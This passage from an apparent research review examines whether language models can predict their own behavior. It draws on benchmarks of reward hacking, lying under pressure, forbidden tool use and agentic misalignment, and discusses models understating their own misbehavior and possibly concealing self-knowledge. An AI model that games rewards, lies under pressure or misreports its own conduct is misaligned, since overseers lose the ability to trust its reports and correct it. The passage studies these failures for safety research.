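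The researchers chose their prompts and settings on one set of conditions and kept another set for a final test, which they scored once, because trying many prompts and reporting the best score would make the predictions look better than they are. For the MMLU tests, they used 34 subjects for development and 23 for the final test. The agentic misalignment test had no development set, so they used settings chosen on the other tests. Before scoring the final test, they wrote down 13 outcomes they expected. Nine came out as predicted, one partly did, and three did not.

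The researchers also had to account for noise in the measured rates, especially in the airline tests, where a model attempted each task only eight times. To estimate the *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation possible given this noise, they simulated repeated measurements and took the square root of the correlation between them. For example, if repeated measurements correlate at 0.81, the ceiling is 0.9.

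The analysis excluded cells with a ceiling below about 0.71. It also excluded cells where the model behaved the same way in every condition, because there was no order to predict. GPT-5.5, for example, never used a forbidden tool in any of the ten conditions. These exclusions left 93 of the 108 cells.

### How much of the behavior is specific to one model?

Asking about "you" can reveal self-knowledge only where models behave differently from one another. The researchers estimated this *model-specific share* of each behavior with the formula introduced earlier, $1-(r/c)^2$, where r is a model's correlation with the cross-model mean and c is the noise ceiling. Dividing r by c estimates what the correlation would be without measurement noise. Squaring this gives the share of the variation across conditions that the other models' average accounts for, and the remainder is the model-specific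 share.

Suppose Llama-3.3-70B's rates of giving in to pushback correlate with the cross-model mean at r = 0.6, and the ceiling is c = 0.9. Then r/c is 0.67, its square is 0.44, and the model-specific share is 0.56. Without the correction for noise, the share would be 0.64, because some measurement error would count as model-specific behavior.

The shares given earlier ranged from about 0.04 for knowledge to about 0.97 for airline rule-breaking. We therefore learn little when a model shows no self-knowledge about its MMLU accuracy, but we would learn more from the same result on airline rules.

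These shares are upper limits on what a model could report about itself. A model might reliably give in more often on law than on history because of an accident of training, yet be unable to report it. The shares also depend on which other models are in the study, because in a group of near-copies almost nothing would be specific to any one model.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) also found little sign of self-knowledge about MMLU accuracy. Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B were both trained to predict which MMLU questions Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

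But a missing self-advantage on a task like this can also be misleading. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Classifiers that read another model's internal activity usually did about as well as those that read the model's own. However, any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so signs that one would succeed were also signs that the other would.

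When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, classifiers that read a model's own internal activity predicted whether it was right about 5% better on factual questions than classifiers that read the other model's activity. They had no such advantage in math. So a model can contain private information that doesn't show up when models mostly behave alike. But the classifiers read internal activity directly, and a model may not use that information when someone asks it a question.

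### Changing the subject of the question

Blandfort and Pawar first asked for predictions based only on a description of the situation. In one version, they asked how often "you" would act in a certain way in 100 such situations. In the other, they asked about "100 capable AI agents" in the same situation. The average correlation with the model's own behavior was +0.04 for the self-reports and +0.16 for the answers about AI agents.

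They then used an *item-informed question*, which shows the model the exact test items used to measure its behavior. In the pushback test, the model sees an MMLU question and the user's objection, and predicts the outcome for that item. They asked about up to 20 items per condition, one at a time, and averaged the predictions to get a predicted rate.

When the items were in view, the score was +0.24 for the question about "you" and +0.28 for the generic question. The table gives the results for each test, with the model-specific share where the paper reports it.

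| Test | Model-specific share | Items, about "you" | Items, about AI in general | Cross-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Reward hacking | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Pushback | intermediate | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Lying under pressure | intermediate | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| Forbidden tools | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Airline hand-offs | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
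| Demographic bias | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Airline rule-breaking | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Agentic misalignment | no figure | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| **Average over cells** | | **+0.24** | **+0.28** | **+0.53** |

The average difference between the two item-informed questions was −0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.03. The researchers had predicted that asking about "you" would have an advantage of less than 0.05, a margin they set at one-fifth of the item-informed score in development. On the eight tests this prediction covered, the upper end of the interval was +0.04, so the prediction narrowly held. The interval also assumes that the cells are independent, but all the setups in a test share the same conditions, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, and a small advantage for "you" remains possible.

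If models used self-knowledge when asked about "you", we would expect asking about "you" to do better where models differ most. It did better by 0.20 on each of the two airline tests. But it did worse by 0.37 on forbidden tools, where the model-specific share is also high, and the wording made no difference on demographic bias. The average difference over these four tests is almost zero.

The demographic bias result is the most informative of the four because its test has the most conditions, models differ a lot on it, and the items contain everything the model saw when the researchers measured its behavior. In the airline and forbidden-tool tests, the model sees only how the task begins, so it would have to forecast a long interaction. A low score there could reflect the difficulty of forecasting as well as a lack of self-knowledge. The airline tests also have just seven conditions each.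 With so few, two unrelated sets of numbers have a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, over a third of the time.

The cross-model mean scored +0.53, much higher than either question. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the cross-model mean uses measured behavior on the same conditions, while the model has only the text. Still, it shows that the conditions differ in predictable ways that the models' answers mostly miss. Good self-knowledge would have stood out most clearly on airline rule-breaking, where the cross-model mean has no predictive value, but the question about "you" scored only +0.11 there.

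### Why are self-reports from a description so weak?

When models had only a description to work from, they made better predictions if the question asked about AI in general instead of "you". Some of this improvement could come from how the researchers asked and scored the questions.

Random variation between answers is an unlikely cause, because the models gave much the same predictions each time. When the researchers split the repeated predictions into halves, the reliability was between 0.8 and 0.95.

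The models might have imagined different situations from the ones in the benchmark. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 write new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured the models' behavior in those too. If the models had imagined something else, their answers should have fit the new scenarios better. For reward hacking, the correlation between their answers and their behavior was −0.02 in the new scenarios and +0.18 in the benchmark. Only for demographic bias did the answers fit the new scenarios better, with a correlation of +0.53, compared with +0.35 for the benchmark.

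The form of the question made more difference. When the researchers described two situations and asked in which one "you" would be more likely to act that way, the answers scored +0.22, compared with +0.16 for the generic question about rates. None of the study's 15 prediction methods asks for the same choice about AI in general, so we don't know whether asking about "you" helps in comparisons. The +0.04 therefore applies to asking models for percentages, and models predict themselves somewhat better when they only have to compare two situations.

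The improvement from showing test items seems to come from the items themselves. In a separate check on development data, the researchers explained how they measured the behavior but showed no items. In the cells where both versions could be scored, the correlation was on average 0.06 lower with this explanation than with the plain description.

### Removing "you" from the description as well

The original generic question had two weaknesses. It differed from the self-report in more than its subject, because it had an extra introduction and asked about 100 agents instead of 100 situations. It also left "you" in the description of the situation, so the model could still have been answering about itself. If it was, replacing the self-report with the generic question would lose nothing.

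Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared five versions of the question. Version A is the original self-report, and version E is the original generic question. Version B changes only the subject of A's final question. Versions C and D use a description rewritten to be about "an AI assistant", and D's description and question don't contain the word "you".

| Version | Description | Final question | Score from a description | Score with test items |
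|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | About "you" | About "you" | +0.11 | +0.32 |
| B | About "you" | About AI in general | +0.19 | +0.37 |
| C | About an AI assistant | About "you" | +0.07 | +0.37 |
| D | About an AI assistant | About AI in general | +0.06 | +0.38 |
| E | About "you", with an extra introduction | About 100 AI agents | +0.18 | +0.34 |

The rewritten descriptions give the same facts in the same order and are within 15% of the original length. Keeping the length similar guards against the prompt-length problem that Lederman and Mahowald found in their experiment.

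The experiment used the six smaller models and the development conditions, so its results were not confirmed in a final test. The scores from a description cover eight tests (48 cells). The scores with test items cover five tests (30 cells), which are knowledge, pushback, reward hacking, demographic bias and forbidden tools.

Versions B and E scored almost the same, so the extra introduction and the "100 agents" wording don't explain why the generic question scored better from a description. Changing only the question's subject raised the score from +0.11 to +0.19 (p = 0.03).

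The scoring rule accounts for a small part of that rise. The researchers gave a correlation of zero to any model that predicted the same rate for every condition, which happened in 14 of 48 cells for version A but only 6 for version B. Without those cells, the averages are about +0.16 and +0.22, so most of the gap remains. Zero is a reasonable score if the goal is to use the predictions, because a constant answer doesn't show which condition is riskier. But a model that always answers 0 may still have information about itself that it doesn't report.

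Changing the subject between versions C and D made no detectable difference. The rewritten description lowered the generic question's score from +0.19 to +0.06, and the question about "you" scored only +0.07. Because neither question drew much information from the models, the similar scores are only weak evidence about where that information came from.

The comparison with test items is more useful, since both versions scored close to +0.4. The difference was −0.01, with an interval from −0.08 to +0.06. Removing "you" from both the explanation and the question did not detectably lower these models' scores.

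The test items stayed the same because they were what the researchers had measured. In version D of the pushback test, the model still reads the MMLU question and the user's objection, which could prompt it to work out its own reply. The experiment therefore shows that the researchers' own use of "you" isn't needed for accurate answers, but the items could still prompt disguised self-report.

### Do the two answers differ where the model differs?

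Two versions of a question can get different answers that are equally accurate. When the researchers averaged the item-informed predictions for each condition, the answers to versions A and B correlated at only +0.43, and those to C and D at +0.59. So replacing "you" changes which conditions a model predicts will be worst, and self-knowledge could explain part of that change.

In all four versions of Blandfort and Pawar's direct test, described earlier, the gap between a model's two answers was almost uncorrelated with how its behavior differs from the cross-model mean. None of the four intervals extended above +0.13. Even at that correlation, model-specific behavior would account for less than 2% of the variation in the gap (0.13² is 0.017).

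The averages make the test look somewhat more decisive than it is. In two of the five tests with items, knowledge and reward hacking, at most about a tenth of the behavior is model-specific, so these tests would pull the average toward zero even if the models predicted their own behavior well. The pushback result of +0.22 for versions C and D would be worth repeating with more models, because models differ on that behavior.

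### Frontier models

It is unclear whether larger models predict their own behavior better. On the four tests where the frontier models' behavior varied enough for a comparison, their item-informed predictions about "you" scored +0.36, against +0.32 for the smaller models. Their self-reports from a description were better by 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is wide enough to include a real improvement.

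Changing the subject of the question made little difference for frontier models either. Across all tests, with items in view and reasoning off, they scored +0.21 when asked about "you" and +0.17 when asked about AI in general. With reasoning on, the scores were +0.33 and +0.34. Reasoning seems to have helped them interpret the items, whichever AI the question was about.

The stronger models released since then also seem to have little self-knowledge. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt that usually gives this information. They could name their model family but not their version or whether they were, for example, a Haiku or an Opus. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much weaker Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own score on an index of general capability. The models barely changed their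 estimates even when they could use the web and test themselves by writing code.

Variengien suggests that models' views of themselves may come more from training text about earlier AI systems than from their own behavior. If so, models would draw on much the same source to answer a question about "you" and a question about AI in general. But the experiments were quick, dealt with identity and ability, and didn't compare the two questions.

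### The remainder beyond the cross-model mean

One result does leave some room for self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar checked whether a model's predictions contain any information about its behavior that the cross-model mean lacks. They used a *partial correlation*, which measures how two things are related after removing what both share with a third:

$$r_{py\cdot m} = \frac{r_{py} - r_{pm}\,r_{ym}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{pm}^2)(1-r_{ym}^2)}}$$

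Here p is the model's prediction, y is its measured rate and m is the cross-model mean. Suppose that in a pushback test, p correlates at 0.4 with y and at 0.3 with m, and y correlates at 0.7 with m. The partial correlation between p and y, controlling for m, is then 0.28, so the predictions contain some information about the model beyond what the cross-model mean provides. If p instead correlated at 0.57 with m, the partial correlation would be about zero, and all of the predictions' apparent accuracy could come from what models have in common.

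For self-reports from a description, the remainder was +0.04, with an interval that included zero. For item-informed predictions about "you", the remainder was +0.12, with an interval from +0.05 to +0.20. It was positive in 52 of 87 cells, compared with about 44 expected by chance. Most of it came from two tests, demographic bias (+0.15) and pushback (+0.21). Before the final test, the researchers had predicted a positive result for demographic bias but not for pushback.

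A model with self-knowledge should produce a positive remainder, but so could a model without any. Its predictions might reflect that a wrong option in one pushback item sounds especially convincing. Any careful reader could notice this, but the average behavior of a few other models, which is measured with noise, may not fully capture it. The partial correlation could then be positive because the model used extra information about the item, not about itself.

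The remainder is also too small to be of much practical use. On the development data, combining the cross-model mean with the item-informed predictions, using weights learned from the data, raised the score for demographic bias from +0.49 to +0.53 but lowered it for knowledge and both airline tests.

Some of the remainder could still be real self-knowledge about particular items. The self-advantage that Naphade and colleagues reported came from open-ended tasks with no standard answer, which they chose so that different models would respond differently. In their ethical dilemmas, GPT-5.2 first chose between two actions without reasoning. It also predicted, again without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning, and these predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its first answers were. Each prediction was about one dilemma that the model was shown, much like an item-informed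 prediction about one pushback exchange.

If reading an item gives a model information about its own reply, the subject swap suggests that the model uses this information about equally whether the question is about "you" or "AI agents in general". The remainder would then be a small amount of self-report, present even in the answers about AI in general. If the remainder instead comes from reading the items carefully, a model's answers should fit other models' behavior about as well as its own.

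## Whose behavior do the answers fit best?

A *transfer test* compares one model's answers with every model's measured behavior. Suppose Llama and Qwen each predict their own rate of giving in to pushback in each MMLU subject. We can correlate Llama's predictions with Llama's measured rates and then with Qwen's. If Llama's predictions draw on self-knowledge, they should correlate more strongly with Llama's rates than with Qwen's.

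The table shows three possible outcomes, with invented correlations.

| Whose answers | Whose behavior | Models know themselves | Models share a general belief | Shared belief, and Qwen is more typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Average fit to own behavior** | | **0.6** | **0.4** | **0.4** |
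| **Average fit to the other's behavior** | | **0.2** | **0.4** | **0.4** |

In the last column, both models' answers fit Qwen's behavior better than Llama's, because Qwen behaves more like the typical assistant that both models describe. If we had tested only Qwen, this would have looked like self-knowledge. Self-knowledge requires each model's answers to fit its own behavior better than the other model's. We average over both models to remove the effect of one being more typical. The *self-advantage* is the average fit to a model's own behavior minus the average fit to the other model's behavior.

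Testing both models also helps control for differences in ability. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to judge whether their own and each other's MMLU answers were correct, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because it answers more of the questions correctly itself (it scores 83.5% on MMLU, against Llama's 78.3%). Qwen lost this advantage when the models saw only the questions, without the answers.

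Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to estimate how likely an edit to a prompt is to change a model's answer. Qwen could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could. However, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage in predicting themselves, so the result depends on the pair of models compared.

### The result across nine tests

Blandfort and Pawar ran the transfer test on the item-informed answers about "you". In the final test, these answers correlated at +0.27 with the answering model's behavior and at +0.25 with other models' behavior. The +0.27 is slightly higher than the +0.24 in the main results, probably because the transfer test skips constant answers instead of scoring them as zero.

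A self-advantage of +0.02 seems to rule out much self-knowledge, but models that behave alike would produce a small self-advantage even if they knew themselves well. We can estimate how alike they would have to be. If model A's answers contain only A's own rates plus random error, then their fit to model B is

$$r(a_A, y_B) = r(a_A, y_A) \times r(y_A, y_B)$$

where a stands for answers and y for measured rates. To get from 0.27 to 0.25, the two models' rates would have to correlate at about 0.93. In fact, a model's rates correlated at only +0.53 with the average of the other models' rates, and two individual models usually agree less than that. Pure self-reports should therefore fit other models at about 0.14 or less. This is a rough estimate, because it combines averages over different tests and ignores noise in the measured rates. Still, +0.25 is much closer to what a general belief would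 produce.

Some results are consistent with a small self-advantage. The six smaller models' answers fit their own behavior 0.09 better than one another's, though the paper gives no margin of error for this difference. The frontier models' answers fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own, with differences of −0.01 with reasoning off and +0.03 with reasoning on.

On the development conditions, the self-advantage had been larger in two of the tests, at +0.21 for forbidden tools and +0.17 for knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar predicted in writing that it would again be concentrated there. In the final test it was −0.11 for forbidden tools and +0.03 for knowledge. (For all the development tests together, the paper gives +0.03 in one place and +0.08 in another.)

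Self-reports from a description were even less specific to the model. Among the smaller models, self-reports about demographic bias correlated at +0.74 on average between two models, but at only +0.35 with the model's own behavior. For knowledge, the figures were +0.38 and +0.12. On forbidden tools, every model gave the same denial every time. The models seem to share a description of AI assistants, which they give in the first person when asked about "you".

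In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) looked for self-knowledge of another property that exists only across many outputs. They had models forecast the same basketball games several times and collected the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed, such as how many turnovers a team had forced. Models that tried to name these questions in advance did at most marginally better for their own forecasts than for another model's, and they did badly on both. In the main comparison, the questions they named matched the real disagreements less often than randomly relabeled questions would have. Accuracy this low left little room for a self-advantage to appear.

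### Asking every model about every model by name

The transfer test uses answers about "you". A more direct test is to ask each model about named models. Blandfort and Pawar asked each of the six smaller models the description-only questions about all six by name, including itself. A model with self-knowledge should predict its own behavior under its own name better than the other five predict it.

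On forbidden tools, every model answered with the same denial whichever model the question named. On pushback, the answers barely varied and didn't follow any model's behavior. Only the knowledge test produced answers that differed depending on the model named. The table shows how well those answers correlated with the named model's accuracy across MMLU subjects.

| Named model | Its own answers | Average of the other five models | Best of the other five |
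|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.17 | +0.17 | +0.29 (Llama-3.3-70B) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +0.05 | −0.13 | +0.06 (DeepSeek) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +0.30 | +0.26 | +0.45 (Llama-3.3-70B) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.07 | +0.39 | +0.50 (Qwen) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.31 | +0.08 | +0.38 (GPT-5.4 nano) |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | +0.07 | +0.13 | +0.37 (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| **Average** | **+0.16** | **+0.15** | |

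On average, models predicted themselves no better than they predicted one another. All five other models predicted Llama-3.3-70B better than it predicted itself, with correlations from +0.29 to +0.50, compared with +0.07 for its own predictions. No model was the best predictor of itself, but this would happen by chance about a third of the time.

The test is weak evidence against self-knowledge, because only about 4% of the behavior on the knowledge test is specific to one model. It is better evidence about how models use a name. Llama-3.3-70B's answers correlated at +0.45 with GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy when the question named GPT-5.4 nano, but at −0.52 with Gemini's when it named Gemini. Since the models do poorly on mostly the same subjects, this gap probably comes from Llama changing its answers with the name rather than from real differences between the other two models. Llama seems to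 have been wrong about Gemini's strengths.

Blandfort and Pawar also asked Claude Sonnet 4, which was not one of the six models under test, about each of those models by name. Its answers about different models correlated with one another at up to +0.82. They fit the named model's behavior about as well as they fit the other models' behavior, with differences from −0.03 to +0.05 across four tests. Naming a model in a third-person question therefore doesn't guarantee an answer about that model.

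### Traces of the answerer in answers about others

The result closest to a disguised self-report came when Blandfort and Pawar showed each of the six models the exact test items and asked how a named model would do on them. For example, Llama-3.3-70B might read a physics question and predict whether GPT-5.4 nano would answer it correctly. The experiment covered the knowledge and forbidden-tool tests and used the development conditions.

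On the knowledge test, answers about the model's own name correlated at +0.41 with its behavior, while answers about other names correlated at only +0.21 with the named models' behavior. This gap alone would suggest self-knowledge, but the researchers then scored the answers about other models against the behavior of the model that gave them.

| Answers about | Scored against | Knowledge | Forbidden tools |
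|---|---|---|---|
| The answering model, by name | The answering model | +0.41 | +0.27 |
| Another named model | The named model | +0.21 | no figure |
| Another named model | The answering model | +0.28 | +0.25 |

On the knowledge test, a model's answers about another model fit the behavior of the model answering better than that of the model it was asked about. For example, Llama's predictions about GPT-5.4 nano would match Llama's behavior better than GPT-5.4 nano's.

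Blandfort and Pawar attribute this to the model processing each question as if it had to answer it, no matter which model it is asked about. For example, if two options in a physics question seem equally plausible to Llama, it may predict that GPT-5.4 nano will get the question wrong. If GPT-5.4 nano answers correctly and Llama doesn't, the prediction fits Llama's behavior instead. Llama has used information about itself that another model might lack, but it got this information by processing the question, not from knowledge of its own tendencies.

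This account explains why a model's answers about other models partly fit its own behavior, but not why its answers about itself fit even better. On the knowledge test, naming the model itself instead of another model raised the fit to its behavior from +0.28 to +0.41, but on forbidden tools it made almost no difference (+0.27 against +0.25). The gain on the knowledge test may come from self-knowledge that the model uses only when the question is about itself. Alternatively, another model's name may lead it to adjust its estimate using beliefs about that model, such as Llama's apparent beliefs about Gemini, which would make the answers fit its own behavior less well.

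Projection would produce the same numbers, so the trace also doesn't show that the model is indirectly admitting something about itself. Questions about "a similar AI" normally describe a situation in general terms and give the model no actual item to process, so we can't learn much about them from the trace.

The finding needs to be repeated before we rely on it. It comes from six models and two tests, and the difference between +0.28 and +0.21 has no reported margin of error. Both tests lost their self-advantage in the final test, and the researchers ran the named questions only on the development conditions. If reading the items reliably left a strong trace of the answering model, the final transfer test should have shown a self-advantage, and it mostly didn't.

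The transfer test gives one other small sign of such a trace. When Blandfort and Pawar ran it on item-informed answers about AI in general, they found a self-advantage similar to the one for answers about "you". No rewording of either question produced a self-advantage above +0.07. If this small advantage is real, w in the weighted-answer model is slightly above zero for both questions.

### Do models read their own records better?

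Another way to test for self-knowledge is to give a model and an outside predictor the same evidence about the model, then see whether the model predicts its own behavior more accurately. Blandfort and Pawar showed each model its measured rates on some conditions of a test and asked it to predict its rates on the others. For example, they might show Llama how often it had given in to pushback on law, history and several other subjects, then ask it to predict its rate for physics. They gave the outside predictor, Claude Sonnet 4, the same record and told it which model the record described.

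The analyst's predictions correlated with behavior at +0.28, compared with +0.19 for the models' predictions about themselves. Where both had scores, the average difference was 0.10, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.19. If the models had useful private information about themselves, it wasn't enough to make up for whatever advantage the analyst had.

But the analyst may be better at this kind of forecasting, so the comparison could miss some self-knowledge in the models. The analyst's answers without any record suggest that part of its lead came from what it already knew. For example, its predictions about forbidden tools were varied and sometimes accurate, while all the models under test answered with a constant denial. Seeing the record improved the analyst's predictions by 0.08 and the models' predictions about themselves by 0.13, but the researchers could calculate these gains only for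 partly different sets of cells.

To separate self-knowledge from forecasting skill, the researchers ran five tests in which each of the six smaller models read the records of all six. Every model saw a given record in the same conversation. The researchers could then compare how well each model predicted itself with how well it predicted the others, for example whether Llama predicted Llama from Llama's record better than it predicted Qwen from Qwen's.

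Models predicted behavior no better from their own records (a correlation of +0.24) than from other models' records (+0.25). With the reader held constant, the gain from reading its own record averaged zero and ranged from −0.06 to +0.02 across tests. This comparison is stronger evidence than the one with the analyst, because a skilled reader would do well on both kinds of record.

The instructions called the subject "another AI model" even when a model was reading its own record, which could have discouraged it from using self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by comparing the results with those from the original version, which had no such introduction. The introduction changed the correlation by only −0.01, so it probably wasn't suppressing much self-knowledge.

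### Averaging other models' answers

To predict Llama's behavior, for example, Blandfort and Pawar averaged the other models' item-informed answers about themselves. Although none of these answers was about the target model, the averages correlated with its behavior at +0.35, compared with +0.24 for the target's own answers. On the eight tests for which the researchers had made predictions in advance, the averages' correlation was higher by 0.11, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.19.

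An average of many answers has an advantage over a single answer even when no individual answer is better, so other models don't necessarily know Llama better than Llama does. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) explains that forecasters make partly independent errors, and averaging cancels them while keeping the information the forecasters share. If the wording of an item misleads one model, it may not mislead the others, so the average moves less.

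We can calculate how much averaging could help. Suppose each of n models' answers correlates at r with the target's behavior, and any two models' answers correlate at ρ. If the answers also vary equally widely, their average correlates with the target's behavior at

$$r_n = r\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

The transfer test gives r = 0.25 for a single other model. If the answers of ten other models correlated with one another at ρ = 0.46, their average would reach r = 0.35, which matches the researchers' result. The researchers don't report ρ for the item-informed answers, but 0.46 is plausible, since the smaller models' description-only self-reports correlated at +0.38 for knowledge and +0.74 for demographic bias. Averaging alone could explain the whole lead.

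The benefit depends on how much the models' errors differ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites evidence that different language models make correlated errors, and that more capable models' errors are more correlated. In the formula, ten models would be no better than one if ρ were 1, and their average would reach only 0.28 if ρ were 0.8.

Averaging ten answers from the target model might not make the comparison fair. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also cites research on people in which averaging one person's repeated estimates helped less than averaging different people's. Llama would probably repeat many of its mistakes, so its average could still be less accurate than the other models' average even if it had some self-knowledge.

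Comparing single answers, as the transfer test does, is more informative, and in that test a model's own answers were barely ahead. The average of other models' answers is more useful for predicting behavior than for testing self-knowledge. A company that can't measure how its assistant responds to pushback could ask several models about the same test items and average their answers. If it has measurements of how other models behave on those items, it should average those instead, because the cross-model mean was a better predictor.

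## Why do models describe themselves more favorably than AI in general?

Models predict less misbehavior when a question is about "you" than when it is about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar compared the two kinds of question on the six tests where a high rate means misbehavior. When models had only a description of the situation, their answers about "you" were 15 percentage points lower (95% interval 11 to 19). When they saw the exact test items, the difference was 9 points (7 to 12).

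The researchers added this comparison after scoring the final test, so it is exploratory. They had predicted in advance only that self-reports would not be too high on average on any test. That prediction held for all eight tests it covered.

### The gap on each test

The table gives the signed bias relative to the answering model's own measured rate, in percentage points. Some differences are off by one because of rounding.

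| Test | Description: "you" | Description: AI in general | Difference | Items: "you" | Items: AI in general | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | −8 | +5 | −13 | −9 | −1 | −8 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 | −21 | −16 | −5 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 | +15 | +28 | −13 |
| Forbidden tools | −42 | −35 | −6 | −29 | −19 | −11 |
| Airline rule-breaking | −12 | −5 | −6 | −1 | +6 | −8 |
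| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −17 | −33 | −18 | −15 |
| Airline hand-offs | −38 | −11 | −27 | −17 | −12 | −5 |
| Knowledge | −8 | −15 | +7 | +7 | +5 | +2 |
| Demographic bias | −2 | −5 | +3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

On the knowledge test, where a higher rate is better, models gave higher numbers for themselves than for AI in general, so they don't simply give lower numbers whenever a question says "you". On demographic bias, their answers changed little with the subject of the question. The bias score is the difference in treatment between two groups of applicants, so neither a higher nor a lower number is flattering.

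Airline hand-offs fit the pattern less well. Passing a customer to a human agent isn't misconduct, and in these conversations it is one way to avoid breaking the rules. Yet when models answer from a description, they predict a hand-off rate for themselves 27 points lower than for AI in general. They may treat a hand-off as a failure to do the job, or they may mean that they would refuse the customer's request themselves.

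### Is the error about the self or about others?

Psychologists have found the same kind of gap in people. *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) starts from the finding that people typically think they are kinder and more generous than their peers, which can't be true of the average person. People might overrate themselves or underrate everyone else.

Epley and Dunning asked Cornell students to predict their own behavior and their peers', then compared the predictions with what students did in the real situation. The table combines figures from *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) with the donation figures from *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (Cornell University News Service, 2001).

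| Situation | Prediction for oneself | Prediction for peers | Actual behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Giving part of a $5 fee to charity | about half | $1.80 | $1.53 |

In the daffodil study, the students' predictions were 40 points too high for themselves and 13 points too high for their peers. They overestimated both, but themselves by more, which accounts for the 27-point gap. Two further studies suggested that this is partly because people readily use information about how often a behavior occurs when they predict others, but are unwilling to use it when they predict themselves.

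Such errors can go in either direction. Urban (2024), in *Published in JESP*, describes an attempt to replicate a study in which people behaved more honestly than they had predicted. Chicago Booth's *Holier Than Thou?* summarizes experiments in which people's judgments of themselves and others differed less for ethical actions than for unethical ones. If models resemble people in this respect, their descriptions of themselves and of AI in general should differ most in tests of misbehavior.

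We can divide the models' gap in the same way. Averaged over the six misbehavior tests, their answers from a description were about 22 points too low for "you" and 7 points too low for AI in general. As with the students, most of the error was about the self. On average, the models also described AI agents as somewhat better behaved than the models in the study actually were.

Other evidence shows models overrating themselves. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* compared 24 models' self-reported altruism with their behavior. The gap was largest for grok-4-fast, whose self-reported rate of altruistic action was 89% and whose actual rate was 56%. But five models' self-reports were within five points of their behavior, and one model understated its altruism.

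Reward hacking is a clear exception. Working from a description, models underestimated their own rate of reward hacking by 2 points but overestimated the rate for AI in general by 31, so nearly the whole gap came from overestimating how often other AIs do it. When shown test items, models also overestimated by 28 points how often AI agents lie under pressure. The students' predictions about their peers were fairly accurate in each situation, whereas the models' average for AI in general looks accurate partly because large errors in opposite directions cancel.

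These comparisons use the 12 setups in the study as the standard for AI in general, but the models' answers about it may refer to other systems. If those systems misbehave more than the 12 setups do, the answers understate misbehavior by more than 7 points. If they misbehave less, the answers may be accurate or even too pessimistic.

### Do models hide what they know about themselves?

In the transfer test, the generic answers fit the answering model's behavior at most slightly better than they fit other models' behavior. If these answers were disguised self-reports, that would explain why they are usually less biased, but they should then fit the answering model's behavior clearly better.

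Blandfort and Pawar also tried survey techniques that let people admit something without incriminating themselves. In a *list experiment*, the model reports only how many behaviors on a list it would engage in, once without the sensitive behavior on the list and once with it. The researchers estimate the rate of that behavior from the difference. If models were hiding accurate self-knowledge, this might have revealed it. Across four tests with the six smaller models, the correlation between these estimates and behavior was 0.00 (interval −0.09 to +0.10).

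Other techniques each worked for one model. When asked in slang about using forbidden tools and told that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick gave a nonzero rate for 9 of 23 conditions, and its answers correlated at about +0.47 with its behavior. Other models given the same prompt still denied everything or gave answers unrelated to their behavior. On questions about pushback, one model's answers became informative when it could choose a response that admitted nothing. The information came from how often it chose that response, not from franker estimates.

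Models sometimes hold something back, but there is little sign that they generally hold back accurate knowledge of themselves. The evidence isn't conclusive, because these techniques rely on the respondent understanding that an answer is deniable and feeling safer as a result. A model with something to hide might not answer more openly under that protection.

One further argument that models share a common answer is weak. Blandfort and Pawar base it on their finding that the average of other models' self-reports is too low by almost the same amount as a model's own self-report, for example 8 points against 9 on pushback. But averaged over all the models, these two errors have to be nearly equal whatever the self-reports are, because each model's self-report counts about equally in both.

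A favorable bias doesn't require any self-knowledge. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told some models their true identity and gave others a false one. The models' preferences followed the identity they were given, even when it was false. The paper tested preferences, not models' predictions of their own behavior. Still, a model that favors whatever it takes "you" to mean could give a lower number for "you" without knowing anything about how it behaves.

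### Policy answers and frequency estimates

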